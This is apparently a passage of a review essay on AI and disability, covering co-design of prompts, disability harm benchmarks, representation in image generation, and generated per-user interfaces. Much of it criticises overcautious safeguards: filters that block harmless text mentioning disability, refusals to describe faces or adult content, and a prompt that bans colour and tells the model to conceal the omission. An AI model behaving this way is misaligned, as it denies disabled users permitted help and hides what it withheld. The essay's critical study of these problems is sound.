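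Ryskeldiev doesn't describe any participant writing or approving a prompt, and the researchers set the limits on what the model could change. After the model dropped a link to an extended warranty from an Amazon page, they required rebuilt pages to be at least 90% similar in meaning to the originals and added a step to restore product links. A similarity score for the whole page can still miss one lost offer, so shoppers involved in the decision might instead have listed the things that must never disappear.

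A 2026 design challenge was called co-design but was further removed from it. Francisco, Guasch and Hervás (2026), in *Thinking Outside the [Chat]Box*, asked 35 computer science students and 15 industrial design students in Spain to replace the chat window with something easier for people with intellectual disabilities to use. The requirements came from earlier research with such users and included help with writing prompts and a way to change an answer without retyping the question.

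The computer science students proposed a checker that points out missing information in a prompt, a glossary after each answer, and a traffic light for reliability. The design students proposed answers that appear one step at a time, with a box to tick before the next step, and a "focus mode" that darkens everything except the button the user needs. Both groups wanted the system to start by learning the user's preferences.

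Some of these ideas would probably help Tom and others might not, but the students could only guess which. A green light beside "You can cancel and get your money back" would make the omitted deadline more dangerous, and Francisco and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a model's fabrications in real time is still unsolved. They also plan to replace the percentages in some designs, because abstract numbers may not suit the intended users.

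People with intellectual disabilities did not directly take part in the design work, so Francisco and colleagues call the benefits hypothetical. They also mention that the industrial design teams worked with "real users" but don't say who these users were, which makes their account slightly confusing. They plan to hold workshops with people with intellectual disabilities next.

Professionals and carers are better informed than students, but they are still standing in for disabled people. In *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026), autism practitioners helped to shape a tool for writing stories for autistic children. It makes sense to consult practitioners about the controls, which they will use, but an autistic child could better judge whether a story is patronising. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) interviewed carers when a person's cognitive impairment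 ruled out an interview, and was careful to treat their accounts as evidence of how the person used AI, not of how the person experienced it.

### What outsiders get wrong

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) shows how participants' comments can become a checklist. The researchers paid ten blind and low-vision people in the UK £75 each to discuss pictures of guide canes and braille notetakers, which are electronic devices for reading and writing braille, and to explain which pictures they would show to the public and why. The researchers separated visible features from the reasons behind them, then kept the features that participants agreed were essential. The cane, for example, had to have white sections and a tip, and could not look like a wooden walking stick.

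They also had GPT-4o write a checklist for the same objects. The checklist described the cane reasonably well, but it required the notetaker to have "a display for visual feedback", which a blind person cannot use. A careful expert could have avoided that mistake, but would have had more trouble predicting that participants wanted pictures to show a braille keyboard. Real notetakers have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and participants chose the braille one because it represents tactile culture and supports their campaigns for accessible technology.

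Even a good checklist has to be applied accurately. When GPT-4o applied the participants' checklist to 50 generated pictures of notetakers, it accepted about 20%, while a researcher accepted 8%. The published agreement rates imply that the researcher had rejected roughly three in four of the pictures GPT-4o accepted. GPT-4o was especially bad at judging whether the dots formed valid braille.

Johnson and colleagues describe their one-off workshops as consultation, because the researchers wrote the final checklists. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) gave disabled people more control over a list of harms used to test chatbots. More than 100 disabled people described AI failures in five online workshops. A smaller group of disabled contributors then worked on the list with specialists in provoking AI failures and could veto any category they did not find meaningful.

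The final list has 12 categories, including some that a search for insults or stereotypes would miss. One is "digital strain", which includes answers so long that they overwhelm someone with a cognitive processing difference. Another is the reinforcement of harmful patterns. If someone who is afraid to leave home asks for everything that could go wrong outside, a complete list would answer the question but make the fear worse.

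Kim and colleagues tested three models with 175 prompts and judged 24% of the 525 answers harmful. One automated classifier flagged only 1% of the harmful answers, and another flagged 2%. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary toxicity tools miss polite ableism.

The study also offers some evidence that personal experience of disability affects how people judge harm. Two annotators rated each answer, and on 143 answers one voted "harmful" and the other "safe". A fifth rater, who had no personal experience of disability, decided those cases and reportedly noticed fewer subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience. The overall difference was modest. The fifth rater called 40% of the disputed answers harmful, while half of the annotators' votes on them had been "harmful". The annotators also included the people who wrote the list, so they may have noticed more partly because they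 knew the categories better.

### Image libraries made by communities

Communities can also supply examples of what they want. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked for three months with three organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, that represent blind people or people with dwarfism. Each organisation received funding to define good representation and collect 400 captioned photographs. Blind people in Kenya, for instance, wanted to show blind students and workers, because many people there assume that educating a blind child is pointless.

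*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses those libraries to build a check that generated images must pass. A representative of each organisation rated up to 300 generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate model to imitate each person's ratings. The table shows how closely different measures' rankings of new images matched the representative's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

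| Community | CLIPScore | LLaVAScore | Model trained on the community's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Little people, United States | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore, the measure that favoured wheelchairs, was nearly useless. LLaVAScore, which uses a general model to rate how well an image matches its prompt, did better. The trained models did better still, but their advantage over LLaVAScore could be due to chance. As filters, the trained models let through 20% to 50% of the images that the representatives rated badly, compared with 95% to 100% for the same model without training. They also rejected 10% to 31% of the good images.

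These results depend on one rater per community. The researchers chose this because the representatives had spent months discussing the subject with their members. But when the Kenyan representative for blind people rated images a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54).

The German prosthetics maker Ottobock (2026) used the same Microsoft software for its #DearAI library, released in July on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. According to Ottobock's *Human reality not cyborg cliches*, more than 60 people contributed to the library, which has about 800 images. They chose the themes, explained what each picture shows and decided what to leave out. The pictures show people cooking, working and looking after children, instead of the bionic bodies that image models tend to produce.

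Ottobock has not reported testing whether the library improves any model. The selection could also favour its business, since the people who chose the pictures use its prostheses and some of the pictures came from its own archive. Many people with a limb difference use no prosthesis, and a model trained on this library might learn to show them with one.

Once a library is public, its makers have little control over it. Ottobock requires people to register and agree to terms before downloading. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped the three organisations from Thieme and colleagues' project write their own licences by adapting standard clauses. The organisations could restrict use in particular sectors or require respectful representation, but they still worried about monitoring and enforcing the terms. They had good reason to worry, since Choksi and colleagues describe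 people using AI to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome to sell sexual content.

Every project in the last two subsections involved Microsoft researchers or software. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a company developing AI may prefer to define harms that it can easily fix.

### Is a co-designed template better than an expert's?

The argument for co-design is that disabled people notice faults others miss and are entitled to decide what counts as success. Their right to define success matters a great deal for communication aids, which people use when they cannot rely on speech. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, note that some users manage about two words a minute, compared with over 150 in speech. A model that predicts whole sentences would make these users faster. But correcting a six-word phrase at two words a minute takes three minutes, so a user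 may accept a sentence they would never have chosen. Frisch and colleagues therefore want users to help choose the measures of success, which could include whether the words feel like their own.

None of these projects compared a co-designed template with one that experts wrote for the same task. Johnson and colleagues came closest, but they used GPT-4o's checklist for comparison and judged the differences themselves. Researcher-written templates may be easy to improve on. When Panda and colleagues added a list of assistive technologies to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's average score for education questions about speech impairments rose only from 7.76 to 7.92, and its scores for healthcare questions fell slightly.

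A fair experiment could use the refund rules, with the same model and the same writing time for every team:

- Some teams of accessibility experts write a template alone.
- Others write one, watch people with intellectual disabilities use it, and revise it.
- The remaining teams share the decisions with people with intellectual disabilities throughout.

New participants with intellectual disabilities, who don't know how each template was made, would then use the simplified rules to decide whether they could still get a refund. The researchers would count correct decisions and ask whether the text treated readers as adults. Co-design usually includes a lot of testing, so without the second group of teams, nobody could tell whether any improvement came from the testing or from the shared decisions.

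Each method would also need several teams, since one team may simply write better than another. With $k$ templates per method and $n$ readers per template, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{kn}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the spread between templates made by the same method and $\sigma_P$ is the spread between readers. If $\sigma_T$ is five percentage points, an experiment with one template per method has a standard error of at least seven points, however many readers take part. With eight templates per method, it could fall to 2.5.

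If the second and third methods did equally well, a company could save money by testing instead of co-designing. Some disabled people would still object on the principle of "nothing about us without us", which Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing* also invokes. Their objection is about who should have power over the template, so a test of refund rules could not refute it.

### Small groups and conflicting needs

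A few co-design participants cannot represent everyone. If a share $q$ of users would run into a problem, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen participants would run into it is $1-(1-q)^n$. A group of ten has an 89% chance of including someone affected by a problem that one in five users would meet, but only an 18% chance if the problem affects one in 50. Small groups are therefore likely to miss rare problems. Real groups are also not random samples. For example, all five participants in *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) were men.

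Larger groups find more problems but also disagree more. Across the three communities in Johnson and colleagues' study, two of them in India, participants disagreed on a third of the images. Kim and colleagues' annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether an answer expressed pity (a kappa of 0.09). Johnson and colleagues left contested features out of their checklists, which they acknowledge can favour the dominant view. A template can often offer the disputed choice as a setting, such as whether instructions appear all at once or one step at a time. Showing the refund deadline should not be optional, because anyone who misses it loses money.

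### Pay, and what happens when the model changes

Co-design takes work, and disabled people don't always get paid for it. The five autistic men were not paid for their 90-minute session. Organisers can pay people and avoid asking them to explain the same basic problems again. Johnson and colleagues suggest reusing themes from earlier research, or having people correct a model's draft instead of starting from nothing. Starting from a draft is risky because people may overlook what it leaves out.

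A template can also remain in use after the model it was written for is replaced. Ryskeldiev warns that results with GPT-4o may not hold for smaller or multilingual models. Likewise, a prompt that a group has carefully adjusted to one model may not work as well with another. If the train company switches models, the instruction to put deadlines first may produce deadlines without the refund conditions.

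The group's reasons and test cases should remain useful for longer than its wording. The company can run the new model on the same tickets and count missing deadlines automatically, but it needs people to judge whether the new text talks down to Tom. Kim and colleagues plan to release their prompts for use with future models but deliberately offer no automated judge, so people will need to read each new model's answers. To keep a template co-designed, a company has to budget for the group's time whenever it changes the model.

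## When do safeguards themselves exclude disabled users?

The hidden labels were meant to help people but stopped voice control from finding "Add to plan", and other safeguards can backfire in similar ways. Some withhold information that disabled people want or block harmless text because it mentions a disability. Others apply to everyone but burden disabled people far more. These rules often exist for good reasons, such as privacy and dignity, so dropping one altogether is seldom the best answer.

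### A ban on colour

A blind user who asks which of two shirts is blue might not get an answer from the prototype described in *Audo-Sight* (Ainary, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of North Texas. A camera in a pair of glasses takes a picture, and a model answers the user's spoken question about it. The system then uses NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia tool for restricting what a model produces, to rewrite the answer to be "blind-friendly" before reading it aloud.

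Ainary's introduction recommends leaving out colour and appearance unless they serve a functional purpose, and acknowledges that colour can help people identify objects. That exception would cover Ruth's shirts, but the model instructions that Ainary prints don't include it. They forbid any mention of the colour of an object, person or background, and tell the model not to say that it has left colours out. Ruth might hear only that there are two shirts on the bed, without learning that the system had withheld their colours. Ainary prints only some of the instructions, so the full set could be less strict.

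Some of the rewriting is useful. "The laptop is placed on the table, directly in front of you" is much better than "it's over there". The system also changes "the red box in front of you" to the box next to the user's laptop, which is easier to find by touch, but it could have kept the colour as well. Someone with low vision might spot the red box before the laptop, and someone with no sight might ask a colleague to pass the red one. Banning colour references relies on the stereotype that colour is of no use to blind people, even though the intention is respectful.

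The prototype also blocks a list of phrases, mostly insults and patronising remarks, but also "handicapped", "look at that!" and "watch where you're going". If Ruth asked the assistant to read an old sign for a "handicapped entrance", or a page of a novel in which someone shouts "Look at that!", the filter could block or change words that a sighted person would be able to read.

Ainary compared answers with and without the guardrails and reported large reductions in three kinds of fault: directions that mention colours, praise of beauty that evokes pity, and vague answers. The reduction in colour directions was almost inevitable, because the test counted "Take the blue box" as a fault and the guardrails' rule removes colours. Removing the colour would have counted as an improvement even if the user had asked for the blue box. The guardrails also took an average of 1.34 of the 8.85 seconds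 that users of the glasses would wait for an answer.

Ainary tested the system with VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from real blind people, but reports no trials with blind users and lists them as future work. The system is also a student prototype, so it is weak evidence of what companies do. It is still a useful example of how a sensible principle can lose its exception when it is written into a prompt.

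Studies of blind users give little support for such a ban. Testers of Be My AI, an app that describes photos, told the American Foundation for the Blind that they valued its descriptions of pictures and clothing. In the later survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed, 78% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions used them for photos and 76% for details of objects, such as what was in a can. Some participants wanted fuller descriptions and more control over the level of detail.

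### Filters that react to the word "deaf"

Toxicity classifiers have given high scores to harmless sentences about disability. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested such sentences on Google's Perspective, which scores text from 0 to 1. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44, and "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62. Phutane and colleagues later tested ableist comments on Perspective, and these scored lower on average than "I am a deaf person", although the two tests were years apart and used different texts.

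The training data probably explain part of this. Hutchinson and colleagues examined a public set of online comments and found that human labellers had marked as toxic 21% of those that mentioned mental illness, compared with 8% of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. A classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the mention of mental illness itself as a sign of toxicity.

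The effect was much smaller in longer sentences. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend, such as "a deaf person", raised the score by an average of 0.007, and those they discourage raised it by 0.057. The short sentences are therefore closer to a worst case, but they resemble what someone might type when telling a chatbot about a disability.

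Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, found that all six models they tested were strongly biased against sentences that mention disability. One of the six was VADER, a word-list program. Panda and colleagues later used it to rate the tone of chatbots' answers, so its bias is another reason to distrust those ratings.

More recent filters give a mixed picture. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran about 568,000 texts through five moderation services. The texts included tweets, online comments and plots of films and television programmes. To measure how often a service wrongly blocks text about a group $i$, they used only texts that should pass and calculated

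$$\text{suppression}_i = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable, about group } i)}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

A value of 2 means that the service wrongly flags acceptable text about the group twice as often as acceptable text in general. For services that give a score instead of a yes or no, the researchers compared median scores. The table shows the results for disability. Its middle column covers short sentences that differ only in the group they name, and its last column covers all the texts, adjusted for features such as length and other identities.

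| Service | Suppression in short sentences | Effect of mentioning disability in all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | 2.92 | Higher scores |
| OpenAI (scores) | 1.80 | Slightly lower scores |
| Google Cloud (scores) | 1.65 | Higher scores |
| Claude with a moderation prompt (flags) | 0.89 | Odds of a wrongful flag 6% higher |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 0.16 | Odds 16% lower |
| OpenAI (flags) | 0.00 | Odds 14% lower |

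Proebsting and colleagues conclude that moderation services suppress speech about most identity groups, but only some of the services suppress speech about disability. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged none of the short sentences about disability, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it on similar sentences. But it still scored the disability sentences 1.8 times as high as usual, so a developer who set a stricter cut-off than OpenAI's could cause them to be wrongly flagged.

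Across the services that report reasons, text about disability was more likely than other text to trigger a self-harm warning. There is a strong case for caution, because someone could die if a real suicide risk is missed. But people with depression or chronic pain also need to talk about their lives. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tests ChatGPT's moderation on real therapy transcripts and includes a flagged exchange between a therapist and a client. A chatbot that ends the conversation after such a flag may cut someone off when they most need support. It could instead give a crisis line number and keep talking.

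Developers can also write the distinction between use and abuse into a filter's policy. The policy in *AEGIS* (2024), for example, exempts neutral statements about a group and text that discusses hatred without inciting it. The model applying the policy still has to distinguish these from abuse.

### Descriptions of people

A rule against describing faces may leave a blind user with no way to find out whether her nephew is smiling in his graduation photo. The rule hardly affects sighted people, since they can look at the picture.

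A privacy safeguard became the subject of a public dispute in 2023, when Be My Eyes was testing Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the test grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision people to 16,000 by September. OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) acknowledged that this made it hard for blind people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. Redmond describes heated arguments in Facebook groups among people upset at losing something that had already changed their lives.

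The restriction did not last. A week after the statement, Lane, one of the testers, praised both companies for getting the app through the legal trouble over faces (*Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*, 2023). *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of 14 users, found that Be My AI described people's gender, age, hair and ethnicity. Participants appreciated these descriptions, although the app made mistakes. One suggested that it say "a woman with grey hair" instead of calling someone older.

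Meta's smart glasses have been more restrictive. A blind reviewer for Consumer Reports found that they described clothing, hair colour, facial hair and shoe brands, but would not state anyone's gender or race. She understood the reasons but still wanted the information, for example when looking for a friend in a crowd. In *Big flaw with Meta AI and the glasses*, a 2024 discussion on a forum for blind Apple users, one person thought the glasses could reasonably avoid describing nudity or judging attractiveness, but saw no harm in mentioning a smile, dark hair or a pink dress.

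The argument for leaving gender and race out of image descriptions is that a model can only guess them from a picture, and a wrong guess can hurt the person pictured. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), which discusses Facebook's automatic image descriptions, argues that a label from Facebook can stigmatise someone in a way that one blind user's private guess might not. It cites interviews in which 24 of 25 people thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance instead of presuming identity. A system could mention skin tone, hairstyle and clothes, or a white cane, and let the listener draw conclusions.

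That seems a good default for strangers in a crowd, and it would give Ruth most of what she needs to find her friend. It works less well when the picture is about identity. A description of a civil rights march that mentioned only coats and hats would leave out why the photographer took the picture. If a caption gives the person's identity, or the person has stated it, the system can use that instead of guessing.

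Identifying people by name raises a more serious privacy problem than describing them, and Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking only for descriptions. Meta has considered adding face recognition to its glasses. MacRumors (2026) reports that an internal memo described a plan to release the feature first to attendees of a conference for blind people, but that this release never happened. In the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026), 75 organisations urged the company to abandon the idea. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that Meta removed unreleased code for the feature from its app in June, a day after Wired revealed it.

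Aboulafia (2026) argues in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* that Meta used accessibility as cover for an intrusive product. She points out that disabled people are at higher risk of stalking and violence from partners, which face recognition could make easier. Blind passers-by cannot see the small light that shows when the glasses are recording. But some blind people already use face recognition to recognise others, so a total ban would disadvantage them. A tool that recognised only people who had agreed to let the user store their faces would meet much of that need. The feature Aboulafia describes, by contrast, might have identified anyone with a public account on a Meta platform.

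Rules about sexual or violent content can have the same unequal effect. One sighted participant with a physical disability in Hanuschock and Silverman's study complained that AI refused to describe photos because of adult content. The same filter might stop Ruth from finding out whether a rash on her chest has spread. A deaf or hard-of-hearing participant asked developers not to censor captions, even when children might be watching. Replacing a swear word with asterisks in a caption hides it only from viewers who rely on the caption.

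Audo-Sight's version for museums and other public places estimates the user's age, for example from their voice, and simplifies or blocks sensitive answers for anyone who seems to be under 18. A blind child who asks about an ancient war would get a gentler account, while a sighted child could read the full label on the wall. An adult whose disability affects their voice could be mistaken for a child and get the simplified or blocked answers too.

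### Rules based on a diagnosis

A rule in Jerry and colleagues' system for medication instructions replaces sound with visual alternatives when a patient's profile lists a hearing impairment. That makes sense for alarms, but a patient who hears well enough with a hearing aid and finds reading tiring might want the page to read the instructions aloud. Adding a visual reminder while keeping the sound would protect them from missing the alarm and still let them listen to the instructions.

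Survey results show that a diagnosis poorly predicts which features people use. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 61% of deaf and hard-of-hearing people were among the AI caption users Hanuschock and Silverman analysed. But most of the disabled caption users had full hearing, so a system that offered captions only to people with a recorded hearing loss would miss nine in ten disabled caption users. Similarly, more than a third of disabled people who used AI descriptions were sighted.

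A profile could avoid this by storing choices such as "captions on" and "sound on" separately. The patient could then have both, and someone who gets headaches from noise could turn the sound off without claiming to be deaf. A diagnosis might still be useful for suggesting settings, as long as the person can refuse them.

### Who should be able to lift a restriction?

If a rule protects only the user, the user should normally be able to turn it off. For example, a user can decide whether she wants to hear about colours. Hanuschock and Silverman's report recommends that developers not censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent. But a user can't give up a stranger's privacy. When a rule protects other people, designers can look for a narrower rule, such as one that allows descriptions of people but not their names.

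Research on filters for online abuse shows how people might use such control. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, interviewed 23 disabled social media users, then showed them possible designs in focus groups. The filters would change only what the user saw. Most participants preferred to choose which types of ableist speech to filter, because this made it clearer what the filter would catch. Some had tried blocking individual words but found this laborious and unreliable.

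Participants also favoured warnings that let them decide whether to look at a comment. Another design had AI rewrite abusive comments in milder words, which could hide how hostile the writer was. Removing abuse completely can also be risky, because the user may need to know about a death threat, and Heung and colleagues suggest notifying people of such threats. Many participants doubted that AI could recognise ableism accurately. They worried that it would hide legitimate posts about disability, including posts where disabled people use reclaimed slurs about themselves. The researchers therefore recommend letting users see and reverse the filter's decisions.

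Audo-Sight's instruction not to mention the missing colours is arguably worse than the ban itself, because an override is useless to someone who doesn't know anything is missing. If the assistant had said, "I've left out the colours. Do you want them?", Ruth could have got her answer in a few more seconds.

Asking users every time would soon become tiresome. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used AI captions daily, 47% had to request them or set them up at least half the time. A system should ask once, remember the answer and make it easy to change. UploadVR's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Can Now Give Blind Wearers A Detailed Description* reports that Meta has such a setting, which lets blind and low-vision people choose longer descriptions of what is in front of them. A similar setting could let them choose which features of people the glasses describe.

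### Counting what a filter wrongly blocks

Developers can't tell whether a filter is too strict if they count only the harmful outputs it stops. Suppose a photo description service gets 1,000 requests, 50 of which it should refuse, and its developers compare two filters:

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 50) | 45 | 40 |
| Acceptable requests refused (of 950) | 95 | 10 |

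The strict filter does better in the first row, but the second row shows that it refuses 85 more acceptable requests to stop five more harmful ones. That tradeoff might be worthwhile if the five could lead to someone's death, but probably not if they would only produce a rude remark.

Developers should also report wrongful refusals separately for each disability. The ratio that Proebsting and colleagues use shows whether a filter treats one group worse than average, but it would be 1, indicating equal treatment, even if the filter wrongly blocked half of every group's requests. So they also report the underlying rates. For text typical of generative AI, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 3%, and Claude with a moderation prompt wrongly flagged about 8%.

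A safeguard that wrongly refuses everyone at the same rate can still burden disabled users more. Suppose a service wrongly refuses 1% of acceptable requests. A blind user who asks for 20 image descriptions a day will be wrongly refused about every five days. A sighted person who asks for one a week will be wrongly refused about every two years, and can look at the picture instead.

Counting refusals would still miss cases like Ruth's shirts, where the system answers but leaves out the part she needs. Developers could check how often answers to questions about colour name a colour. For less obvious omissions, they need blind people to judge what matters. A blind tester can't look at the photo to see what the filter removed, so the test should let them hear the answer before and after filtering.

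## Can an interface generated for each person replace one accessible to everyone?

Developers could generate a separate interface for each person instead of writing better rules for blind people or any other group. Few disabled people have tested such interfaces, so there is little evidence that they will make accessible websites unnecessary, as some supporters expect. Accessibility law also mostly concerns what an owner offers the public, however the owner produced it.

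### The case against one page for everyone

Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist who began promoting accessibility in 1996, started much of the current argument. In *Accessibility Has Failed*, Nielsen (2024) judges a design by whether people can learn it easily, work quickly and enjoy using it. He concludes that, by this standard, about 30 years of accessibility work have left computers difficult, slow and unpleasant for disabled people.

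He first blames cost, because few companies can afford to test with people who have every kind of disability. Most therefore ignore accessibility or do just enough to pass a checklist. His second reason, which would hold even if money were unlimited, is that a blind person gets a page designed for sight that a screen reader has turned into a stream of words. A sighted customer can glance at the price, while a blind one has to listen through the page or skip ahead and risk missing something.

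Nielsen therefore wants AI to work directly from a service's data and functions. It would produce a short spoken interface for Ruth, with no underlying visual layout, and simpler text for someone who reads slowly. Designers would write the rules for generating these interfaces. He expected that within about five years, software would generate a new interface at each visit.

Nielsen's point about cost fits WebAIM's scans, in which about 95% of popular home pages still have detectable faults. His point about screen readers is overstated, since users can jump between headings, links and form fields on a well-built page. He also excludes older people and people with low literacy from his verdict, because he thinks ordinary design methods can serve them well through larger type, simpler navigation and plainer text.

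Gregg Vanderheiden, a former chair of the W3C group that writes WCAG, had already published a more careful version of the idea. *Our current approach to accessibility needs to be rethought, reformed, and reimplemented* (Vanderheiden, 2019) proposes an "Info-Bot", a program that can understand and operate any interface that half the population can. It would feed a range of interface generators, each designed by specialists and users for people who face a particular barrier. Companies would help pay for these tools instead of training all their teams in accessibility.

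This version has an advantage because it puts the expertise in one place. A small railway company would not need to know how to write for Tom if a generator built with people like him could do it. Vanderheiden thinks the approach could help people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities in particular, since existing assistive technology does little for many of them. But he expected the change to be gradual, and a later chapter he wrote with Marte and Jordan, *An alternate approach to accessibility involving auto-hyper-personalisation*, calls the approach "supplemental".

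A year after his first article, Nielsen wrote in *Hello AI Agents* that generated interfaces would only be a stopgap. He predicted that from about 2027 most disabled people would have an AI agent that uses ordinary websites for them, and site owners could stop thinking about accessibility. He argued that early mistakes would do little harm because a user could confirm an order before paying. But Ruth would be confirming the agent's description of the order, and to check the order herself she would need a page she can read.

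### Tools made for one person

Ryskeldiev's text-only shopping pages are the best evidence that rebuilding a page can help, but testers compared them only with the original site, not with a repaired version of it.

Jahangir and Ishii describe two tools that run in a browser without installation. They used Claude to generate the first in a single session for a blind user in Nepal, where internet access is unreliable and technical help is scarce. This tool is a simple page with headings, keyboard navigation and built-in speech, and it can work offline after the first visit. The second tool helps people with visual impairments position themselves for video calls. It finds the user's face in the webcam picture and speaks instructions until the face is centred.

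The webcam tool got a perfect accessibility score from automated checkers, but when the researchers tried it with a screen reader, its constant updates overwhelmed the speech output. They added a gap of at least four seconds between messages. They measured loading times and processor use but left studies with participants to future work, so their paper doesn't show whether the person in Nepal could do more with the new page or whether anyone got into the camera's view faster.

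The researchers also propose a theory of how far such tools could go, which they call the Accessibility Capability Boundary. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$B(\Sigma) = \{(u, e) : \text{some } s \in \Sigma \text{ has } V(s, u, e) \geq \theta\}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is a class of systems, such as all AI-generated browser tools, $u$ is a user's abilities, and $e$ is their circumstances, such as a slow connection. $V$ is how useful a system $s$ is to that user, and $\theta$ is the minimum usefulness required. The boundary encloses everyone for whom at least one useful enough system could exist.

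This overstates the case for generation. A model can produce an enormous number of pages, and one of them will probably suit Ruth, but she gets only the one it writes. It is more useful to know the probability that this page reaches $\theta$, which cannot be estimated from the two prototypes.

Jahangir and Ishii also propose a capability score,

$$\text{ACS} = 1 - F(1 - A_d)(1 - A_c)$$

where $F$ is the friction a user has to overcome, $A_d$ is how easily the system can change, and $A_c$ is how well it works with assistive technology. If $A_d$ is 1, the score is perfect whatever the other values are. An endlessly adaptable page that no screen reader could use would get full marks.

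Google calls its version of the idea Natively Adaptive Interfaces. Croak and Sepah (2026), in *How AI tools can redefine universal design to increase accessibility*, say it should close the gap between when a new feature is released and when disabled people can use it. Their prototypes include a video player that lets viewers ask questions such as what a character is wearing. They say such questions can reduce mental effort, but they don't report how many people tried the prototypes or how effort changed.

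### Objections

In 2024, hidde.blog's *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility* objected that there was no evidence that Nielsen's proposal was possible or that users wanted it. ChatGPT now generates working forms and tools during a conversation, which weakens the objection about feasibility, but there is still no evidence that users want what Nielsen proposed.

A more lasting problem is that the system has to find out what each person needs. *Why AI personalisation breaks accessibility* (2026) points out that websites cannot reliably detect assistive technology, and that many disabled people use none. The system must therefore ask people about their disabilities or guess from their behaviour. Telling it about a disability can lead it to give stereotyped answers. If it guesses, it might take heavy keyboard use as a sign of blindness and switch someone with a broken trackpad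 to an audio interface.

In *“AI” won't solve accessibility*, Eric Eggert, an accessibility specialist who used to work for W3C, asks whether a site should look different when he visits it with a migraine. He might finish his task before he had learned the new layout. He also worries that a system would give every screen reader user a text-only page, even though some can see the pictures, or keep vital information from people with cognitive disabilities. He therefore wants the original content to remain available to everyone.

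Individual layouts also make it harder for people to help each other, as one reader commented under Nielsen's article. If Tom rings the railway about his refund, the person on the phone can't tell him to press the second button when every passenger has different buttons.

It could also become unclear who is responsible for faults. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who work on AI at a large technology company. Participants struggled to decide how to handle problems that involved both accessibility and responsible AI, and the guidelines for the two sometimes contradicted each other. One safety analyst had noticed that an image model gave disabled people extra hands. If a generated page were both patronising and impossible to operate, the accessibility and responsible AI teams could easily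 each leave it to the other.

Critics worry most about what owners will do in the meantime. *We need to talk about Jakob* (May) argues that Nielsen gives executives an excuse to put off accessibility work for a future that may never come. *Accessibility in the age of AI* (Gorla, 2026) says that teams may also neglect this work in good faith, believing that they no longer need accessibility experts once they have given their coding agents accessibility instructions.

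### Disabled people who build their own tools

Some disabled people have stopped waiting for owners to provide access and use coding agents to make accessible features or whole apps for themselves. In *Band-aid accessibility* (November 2026), Eggert defends them without reservation, although he distrusts LLMs and would not use one to create anything himself. He notes that years of asking companies for access have often failed. Many screen reader users also feel able to solve such problems themselves for the first time, and they know better than most developers how an interface should work for them.

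He worries about the effects on everyone else. A separate app has to keep up with the original, and its users may lose features when it falls behind. If AI companies raise their prices, disabled people will pay extra for access that others get free. Companies may also do less accessibility work because they assume the community will patch whatever they release.

These positions are compatible. If a blind musician builds an accessible front end for her recording software, she should be able to use it, and the software's maker should still make the original accessible. A blind beginner who doesn't know how to instruct a coding agent needs that fix. Eggert suggests that companies listen to disabled users and hire a blind interface specialist.

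### Generation on an accessible base

Many critics accept personalisation as long as an accessible page remains underneath. Eggert would happily let an LLM turn a request for larger text and an off-black background into browser settings. In *Accessibility in the End of Deterministic Design (Again)*, Gustafson agrees with the designer Anna Cook that a foundation of accessibility makes generated interfaces trustworthy. In *A New Path for Digital Accessibility?*, WebAIM imagines a personal assistant that learns someone's preferences and repairs badly structured pages, but insists that developers would still owe every user equal access.

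A model can also rebuild a page more reliably if the base code already identifies which text is the price and which button cancels the order. Ruth can use the original page if generation fails or takes three minutes, and return to it when she suspects that her version has left something out.

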